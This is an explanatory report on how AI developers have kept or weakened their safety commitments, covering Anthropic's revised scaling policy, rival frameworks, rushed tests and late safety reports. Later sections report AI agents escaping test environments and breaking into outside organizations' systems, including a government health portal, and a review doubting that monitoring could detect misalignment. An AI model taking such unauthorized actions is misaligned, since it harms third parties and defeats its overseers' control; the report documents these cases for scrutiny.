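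The policy still required a lot of work from Anthropic, though the company did not have to pause to do it. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. It expected the security standard to occupy 5–10% of its employees, which would be 265 to 530 people at its present size.

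### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy moved two commitments from the first group to the second: security that could stop hackers working for a government, and the general duty to keep risks acceptably low before going ahead. Moving the general duty also removed the promise to pause.

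Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If it stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Like other appeals to competition, this argument is stronger against a pause of a year than against one of a few weeks. Anthropic could have kept a promise to wait for up to 90 days regardless of its competitors, but it dropped the short pause along with the long one.

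Anthropic's second reason was that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report in which the RAND Corporation had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet defined the ones for ASL-4. It could have kept the pause and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

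The third reason was that the test results were much less clear than Anthropic had hoped. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with people would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

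Unclear results are especially awkward when one reading of them could require a costly pause, because, as Williams and Freund explain, the company then has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, an ability that was one of the RSP's thresholds. It admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the RSP removed the threshold. Crossing it would have required only security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, so these events don't show that Anthropic was avoiding a pause. The next research threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would have required at least ASL-4 security.

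The temptation is real, but removing the penalty is only one way to deal with it. Anthropic could also have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the line, as a nuclear regulator decides whether a reactor may run. That would have removed the temptation and kept the pause, but it would also have given outsiders power over Anthropic's launches.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics of the change argue that the 2023 pledge was valuable only because it might one day force Anthropic to do something it didn't want to do. Because Anthropic removed it as that day approached, they say, it was never a promise, yet the company had enjoyed a reputation for restraint in the meantime. Williams and Freund agree that many people thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

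Anthropic says in its defense that the RSP was always meant to change, and that the company announced the change before any model had triggered a pause. That is better than abandoning the promise just before a launch. The commitment had also been conditional since 2024, but the new policy loosens it further. The 2024 exception let Anthropic follow a careless competitor across a threshold, while the 2026 policy lets it cross first in many cases.

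The RSP seems to have bound Anthropic while compliance required only money and staff time, but the company rewrote it before compliance could require a long pause. Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, so critics go too far if they mean that the policy never bound the company at all.

Williams and Freund reached a mixed verdict in their analysis for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, though they speak only for themselves. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer study. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they thought it better for a company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

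They also valued two additions. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The report also covers some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund note that both additions rely mostly on Anthropic's own account, and that admitting to high risk in a report would attract much less attention than a pause. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and skip the reports.

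### When Anthropic still has to wait

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. The latest version appears to be July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains three commitments that depend on what rival developers do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
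| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall precautions | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first clause applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. This duty ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it still can't make the case.

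The second clause also concerns highly capable models. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. If even one of them cannot, the clause does not apply. When it does apply, Anthropic must be at least as careful as those competitors, and must delay until it is.

The third clause applies to models of any capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce that safeguard for about the same cost as the competitor or less, it will try to match it. Williams and Freund welcome this clause as support for a race to the top. But the clause covers only safeguards that would cost Anthropic no more than the competitor, and Anthropic can launch its models in the meantime.

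The bar for "highly capable" is very high. Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and look likely to accelerate further. Neither of the clauses that require a delay applies to a model that could help terrorists make a known biological weapon but doesn't meet this bar. Anthropic has promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for such a model whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep that promise.

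Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and can't yet show that it is safe. If the nearest competitor is a year behind, the policy requires Anthropic to wait. If several competitors are two months behind and all of them are careful, Anthropic must wait until its precautions match theirs. But if one of them is careless, Anthropic may launch at once. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when all the developers are most tempted to cut corners. As in the race model where everyone knows everything, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it is.

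Unclear information about a competitor also usually leaves Anthropic free to go ahead. Both clauses that require a delay apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it often won't have enough information. Under version 2.2, by contrast, an unclear test result counted against a launch.

Anthropic has added that the clauses are a minimum, and that it remains free to pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. In November 2026 it announced a delay of at least six weeks, which suggests that this statement is more than a formality, though a company can choose to be careful without a written policy.

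### The argument from marginal risk

Anthropic's wider exception in 2024 and its new policy both rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. This argument is more convincing for some kinds of danger than for others.

Suppose five developers each sell a model that a terrorist could misuse to help build a weapon, and the chance of an attack is 2% as long as at least one model is available. If one developer withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, and the chance is still 2%. Each developer can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, although together they are responsible for the whole 2%. A lone pause would achieve nothing in this case, as Anthropic argues, but if all five developers reason this way, none will ever stop.

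Suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and that each of the five models has a separate 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is again about 2%. This time, a developer that stops removes almost all of its 0.4 percentage points, unless its competitors respond by taking more risks. So marginal risk is a weaker excuse for a model that may be dangerous in itself than for one that a criminal could easily replace with another.

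Anthropic has committed that, if it uses the argument, it will describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. These commitments make the reasoning easier to criticize, though Anthropic may know little about its competitors' unreleased models.

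The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve the Risk Report by themselves and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report, which gives the trustees a veto they otherwise lack.

They may not get to use it often. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the policy means, presumably including whether marginal risk played a "major" role. Management can therefore avoid the extra approval by concluding that a model is safe enough in absolute terms. Management again has a reason not to admit that a model is dangerous, since doing so makes the model harder to release. That temptation should be much weaker than before, though, because needing extra approval is a much smaller burden than pausing.

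### How other developers treat their rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks of their own. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with versions the others published in 2025.

| Framework | How competitors can affect it | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | They determine when Anthropic has to delay | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if marginal risk is important |
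| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind may not adopt some measures unless others do | Internal review councils |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | No separate clause, but thresholds depend on what a model "uniquely" makes possible | Senior managers, after an internal review |
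| xAI, Risk Management Framework | No clause as explicit as OpenAI's | Not clearly specified; xAI planned to name an employee responsible for each main risk |

OpenAI set the most precise conditions. Before it lowers a safeguard, it must confirm that another developer has released or built a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that its own change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied even if a competitor was only about to cross a threshold.

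The conditions may still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 30% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because criminals would already be using the other model. The clause works well among developers that have all adopted it, since none of them can be the first to weaken its safeguards, but one developer without such a clause can lower the standard for everyone.

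Google DeepMind's condition is much vaguer. The company recommended certain measures for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and wrote that its own adoption may depend on what others do. It didn't specify how many others, or how it would check. Meta's framework has a similar effect without mentioning a race. If a competitor's model already makes an attack possible, Meta's model arguably doesn't "uniquely" enable it, so Meta's model could fall into a lower risk category because a competitor has released a dangerous one.

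xAI had the most exact threshold. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. Such a rule is hard to bend under launch pressure, but a model can pass it and still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover. xAI also left room to decide that a model's benefits outweighed a bad result.

In all five frameworks, people who work for the company ordinarily decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has the strongest check on this decision, because the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can overrule a decision to release.

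### What would make a policy bind

Sharma proposes that boards test a safety policy by asking whether anyone has the authority to stop a launch, whether the company has the money to sustain a delay, and whether managers who ignore the rules face consequences.

Sharma recommends that the board specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work restarts, and that anyone who overrides a pause be required to record their name and reasons before the release. Anthropic names its decision-makers but doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. Sharma also asks how Anthropic would settle a dispute between management, the board and the trust.

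The power to stop a launch has little effect if the people who hold it can also change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Under version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish amendments before they took effect. It now promises to publish them no later than the day they take effect, so it could announce a lower requirement and launch a model under it on the same day.

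A simple remedy would be for stricter rules to take effect immediately and weaker ones after six months. A company could still correct a mistake in its policy, but it couldn't rewrite the policy to save a launch that was already in trouble. Such a rule would probably have caused Anthropic little difficulty in February 2026, because the company said none of its models was close to requiring a pause.

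Anthropic's commitments to prepare financially for a pause have also weakened over time. In 2023, it promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. By 2024, the equivalent commitment was to hold exercises for a pause in training and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that one might happen. Version 3.4 lists neither among its governance commitments. The change hardly matters now, because Anthropic has more than enough cash for a 90-day delay, but it could matter if its spending commitments grow faster than its sales.

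A company needs to prepare more than cash. Sharma's 90-day test also covers computing bills, promises to customers, forecasts for investors and employees' pay. A contract that guarantees a customer a new model by a certain date makes a pause more expensive even before anyone has tested the model. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts against the policy, which could catch such a clause if the officer looks for it.

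The frameworks are weakest on the consequences of breaking them. Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously, protects them from retaliation and updates the board on reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. If somebody breaks the rules, the company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which could range from a reminder to dismissal.

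Sharma wants any unauthorized override to reach the responsible board committee promptly and to have clear consequences. A small penalty wouldn't deter the people whose decisions matter most. A founder with $20 billion in shares gains $200 million on paper when the price rises by 1%, so losing a year's salary would make no difference, but losing the job might. Mira Murati testified that Altman misled her about whether an OpenAI model could skip an internal safety review. If she was right, a committee that learned of this months later could have punished someone but would have been too late to stop the release.

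Customers could enforce some promises. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI negotiate the right to be told when a developer weakens its protections, to demand a remedy and, where possible, to leave. This would make part of a voluntary policy a contractual obligation, but customers would mostly negotiate for the protections that benefit them.

Anthropic's RSP remains voluntary. Some laws now require developers to have a safety framework, but Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so it could break a promise in the RSP without necessarily breaking the law.

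## How well have AI companies kept their safety promises?

A company's record of keeping its safety promises means little unless one also knows what it promised, because a company can keep every promise by promising very little. A developer that promises to test every model for two months and stops after six weeks has broken its promise, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing can stop after a week and claim to have kept its promise.

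### Three scorecards

Three large studies have compared the developers systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies did what they had promised the American government in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how much developers promise in their safety frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) used a panel of experts to grade policies and conduct together.

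| Developer | Public evidence of keeping White House commitments | Strength of promises in safety framework | Experts' overall verdict, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the first column) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

#### Evidence of doing what was promised

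The White House commitments cover eight subjects, including testing for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The companies scored 53% on average, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

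A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, so some may have done the work and kept quiet about it. This is most likely for the protection of model weights, since a detailed description of the locks would help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero there. (The study gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from the software company Palantir, which gets no points in the text and full marks in the tables.)

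Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't generate sound or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

For a study of launch pressure, the main drawback of yes-or-no scoring is that it doesn't distinguish a thorough test from a rushed one. OpenAI gets the same point for testing a model whether the testers had six months or six days. One of the five points OpenAI missed is more informative. The researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned that point.

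#### How much the companies promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. The scores compare each framework with a deliberately high standard, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it kept a third of its promises. But a framework that combined the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, so every developer could improve a great deal by copying the others.

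The scores are based only on the text of the frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document can outscore a careful one that writes little down. A developer also gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped one of the 12, the Emirati company G42, write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026.

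Some promises were precise enough to check, and the study found that companies had broken them. Six companies that pledged to publish frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, had published none, although they had as much time as the 12 that published theirs.

#### Grading both together

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and called for a pause in 2023. For its 2026 AI Safety Index, seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators, graded each company in six areas and explained their reasons. On a scale where a C is worth 2 points, the institute's average grades were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company did better than a D+ in the area the institute calls existential safety.

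This is the only one of the three that tries to judge conduct as a whole, and the most subjective. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. Some of the experts are well-known critics of the industry. Part of the evidence came from a survey the companies filled in themselves. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect what developers disclosed about their models' behavior later that summer.

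The institute's most relevant finding, which doesn't depend on how the grades are weighted, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the companies did this before governments had replaced the pledges with anything lasting. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the industry despite withdrawing a major promise.

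### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A scorecard based on public documents can't show whether a company's assessment of its own models is sound. To find out, someone has to examine the reasoning and evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this for part of the report Anthropic published in August 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Misalignment is the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably can't do much serious harm without anyone noticing, and that the misbehavior Anthropic knows about would do little damage. It also argues that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about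 is very unlikely, and that safeguards might contain it if it exists.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, and a much stronger successor could remove the main reason for the low rating even if Anthropic took the same precautions.

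Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if it existed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance a model has a serious hidden flaw. If the tests would catch such a flaw 95% of the time, a clean result cuts the chance to about 0.6%. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance is still about 5%. In both cases, the company would report that it had tested the model and found nothing.

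The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR did not find that Anthropic had lied or broken its policy. The company had promised to publish its reasoning, and it did. It could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but asked only for minor changes, which counts in its favor. The review was fairly light, though, and was based only on the internal version of the report.

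In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of AI that automates AI research. By November, METR had much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the February report.

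The published assessment that went with this review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a safety reason and a commercial one, since keeping research methods from rivals slows the race and protects Anthropic's lead. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where it had relied on evidence that readers couldn't see.

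Not every lapse has a commercial explanation. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in the classifiers that screen for weapons material had gone unnoticed for eleven months. This screening was one of its policy's main requirements. Nothing suggests that the company left the gap open to save money, and it reported the failure itself, but during that time people who relied on the promise had less protection than they thought.

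### Tests squeezed by a launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It was one of the first models to go through the tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company had published five months earlier. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the safety team had squeezed those tests into about a week to meet the launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

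One of the critics the Post cited, all unnamed, said that OpenAI "basically failed at the process". An unnamed member of the preparedness team thought the tests were sufficient but admitted that the schedule was tight and that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that it had cut corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. Both sides agree that there was a rush but disagree about whether it did any harm.

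The Wall Street Journal went further that September, citing unnamed sources who said that safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o. They worked 20 hours a day, the sources said, because executives wanted to launch ahead of Google. The sources also said that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report doesn't support this last claim. It rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" category, and the company's framework allowed it to release models with that rating. The launch date fits the claim about Google, and competition is the most likely reason for the rush.

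Even if all of this is true, OpenAI didn't clearly break a promise, because the framework required tests but didn't say how long they should last.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing had become shorter still, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with the new o3 model. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The sources were again mostly anonymous, but METR confirmed part of the story under its own name, writing that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

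OpenAI's answer could be right, and a simple calculation shows how much it would have to explain. Suppose it takes testers a month on average to find a particular flaw, and they are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance of missing it is

exp(−days of testing / 30)

The chance of missing the flaw is about 0.2% with six months of testing and 79% with one week. If automation makes the testers five times faster, one week equals 35 days at the old speed, and the chance is still 31%. To match GPT-4's six months of testing in one week, OpenAI would need testing to be about 26 times faster. That may be realistic for some automated tests. It is less plausible for the outside experts who probe a model by hand, and they were among the people who complained.

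These reports don't show how testing time was lost. A company might shorten testing to beat a rival, or finish training late and keep the launch date anyway. Either way, it fits testing into whatever time remains before launch, which is a commercial choice even if nobody decided to test less.

### Models released before their safety reports

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on their significant new models, covering safety tests and limitations. Outsiders need these reports at launch, when people start using the model. The following dates come from the companies' own publications.

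| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |

Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a safety report when the model became generally available. Anyone with a free account could already use the model when Google said this. The first report was only a few pages long, and critics complained that it left out the results they most wanted to see. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, which Google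 denied. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

Both defenses depend on the meaning of a label that the company chooses. If an "experimental" model doesn't need a report, a developer can make a new model available to millions of people without one and still meet its commitment.

The case against xAI is clearer. Stelling and colleagues cite the release of Grok 4 as an example of a company not following through, because xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results and then released the model without them. An adviser to xAI said publicly that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, so it may have done the tests without publishing the results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left those thresholds out of the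 final version, which it released in August. It may have decided that they were badly designed, but it gave outsiders no way to check.

Commercial pressure only partly explains these delays. A few people can write a report in a few weeks, and publishing it loses a company few sales, but holding a launch until the report is ready could cost a great deal. Companies that treat the report as paperwork to finish after the launch will therefore usually publish it late, even if they have nothing to hide. Until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether a company is late for this reason or because it is hiding something.

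### The warnings before OpenAI's 2026 incidents

The most serious account of a schedule overriding safety came out in September 2026. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, warning that nobody was properly monitoring or securing the company's newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could launch on time. The New York Times first reported the story, which appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

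OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one, an agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September. American and European officials have since begun asking about such incidents.

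The evidence is better than for the 2024 and 2025 stories because Times reporters saw messages in which employees raised the alarm, so it is very hard to argue that nobody had thought of the danger. The claim that OpenAI added no further security measures is less certain. It comes from the workers, who are unnamed because they weren't allowed to speak publicly. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

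If the account is accurate, the executives themselves cited the launch date as their reason for going ahead, whereas in the GPT-4o case outsiders have to infer a commercial motive from the timing. The employees warned about the right stage of the work, but better monitoring might not have prevented the attacks, because it might have caught the models only after they had got out.

Independent security researchers told the Times that they had found flaws through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would expose its code and users' chats. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. No launch depended on ignoring an outsider's bug report, which suggests that OpenAI may have given security a low priority in general, perhaps because it had grown so fast. A launch date would then only have made an existing problem worse.

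#### Similar incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic also had incidents, but no evidence has emerged that a schedule caused them. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

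Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic found that case in August while collecting records to share with METR, so preparing for the outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents has changed. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence that the models had bad goals. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. That October, Nathan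 Calvin of the AI policy group Encode listed the letter among Anthropic's failings. In a reply discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, but he stood by its overall record and said it had often accepted commercial costs for safety.

Anthropic had an interest in telling Congress that a wrong setting was to blame, because a setting is easier to fix than a model. That doesn't prove the letter was a calculated attempt to protect sales, since people who have just discovered an embarrassing mistake often start with the mildest explanation.

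The two companies had similar kinds of incidents, so an escape is not in itself evidence that a developer put speed ahead of safety. The OpenAI case differs because employees warned executives that the monitoring was inadequate and, according to the Times, the executives went ahead. Anthropic's staff seem not to have known that the tests were connected to the internet.

### Safety teams that closed

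In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

Leike publicly explained his departure, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised 20%. The four-year deadline makes a broken promise hard to prove, since OpenAI could say that it meant to supply most of the computing power later. But Leike described the shortage on the record, and commercial pressure is a natural explanation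 for it, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't serve customers or train the next product. The departures are harder to explain by money alone, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier and his position at OpenAI was difficult whatever the team's budget.

Accounts also conflict over the break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for testing models for catastrophic risks. Testers may find problems earlier if a reorganization moves them closer to the people who build the models, but they may find it harder to object if they report to the managers who set launch dates. Who now runs the tests and whether that person can delay a release matter more than what the team is called.

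### Two resignations and a call to leave

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, offered the closest thing to a rebuttal. Speaking for himself, he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. He and Coxon may hold similar views of the danger, but they disagree about whether a responsible person can keep building the technology despite it.

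David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Both people put their names to their criticism, which makes it more credible than an anonymous quotation, and both gave up well-paid jobs. Robinson was also in an unusually good position to compare OpenAI's public account of its models with what its staff had found. But a judgment that a culture is broken or a company is irresponsible is not evidence that the company broke a particular promise, and outsiders can't check it the way they can check the date of a safety report. Outsiders also can't tell from two resignations what most safety staff think, because satisfied employees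 rarely announce that they are staying.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The obvious objection is that if a company's most worried employees leave, fewer people will remain to send warnings like the ones OpenAI's executives received. OpenAI also carried on after about half of Rosie Campbell's safety team left.

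On the other hand, the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives still worked there, and their warnings made no difference to the tests. Staff who stay can also make a company look more careful than it is. Whether leaving works better probably depends on how many go and whether the company can replace them. Amodei's account of the race to the top gives Bengio some support, because Amodei says rivals take a safety practice seriously once they have lost a few job candidates over it. If so, losing experienced researchers should have a stronger effect, provided they say publicly which practice drove them out.

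## When have AI companies given up revenue for safety?

AI companies have saved time or money by rushing safety tests and publishing safety reports late, but they have sometimes given up time or money for safety. How strongly such a choice suggests that a company values safety depends on what it cost, whether the company expected that cost, and whether a company that cared only about money would have done the same.

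Two early decisions to hold back a model are weak examples of a company knowingly giving up revenue for safety. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. It had no product to sell at the time, so it lost almost no revenue. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished a first version of Claude and chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. ChatGPT came out that November and gained about a hundred million users in two months. Anthropic may have given up a lot of revenue, but hardly anyone, including OpenAI, had expected a chatbot to be worth that much.

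### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better evidence, and a lawsuit has put most of the details on record. This account comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

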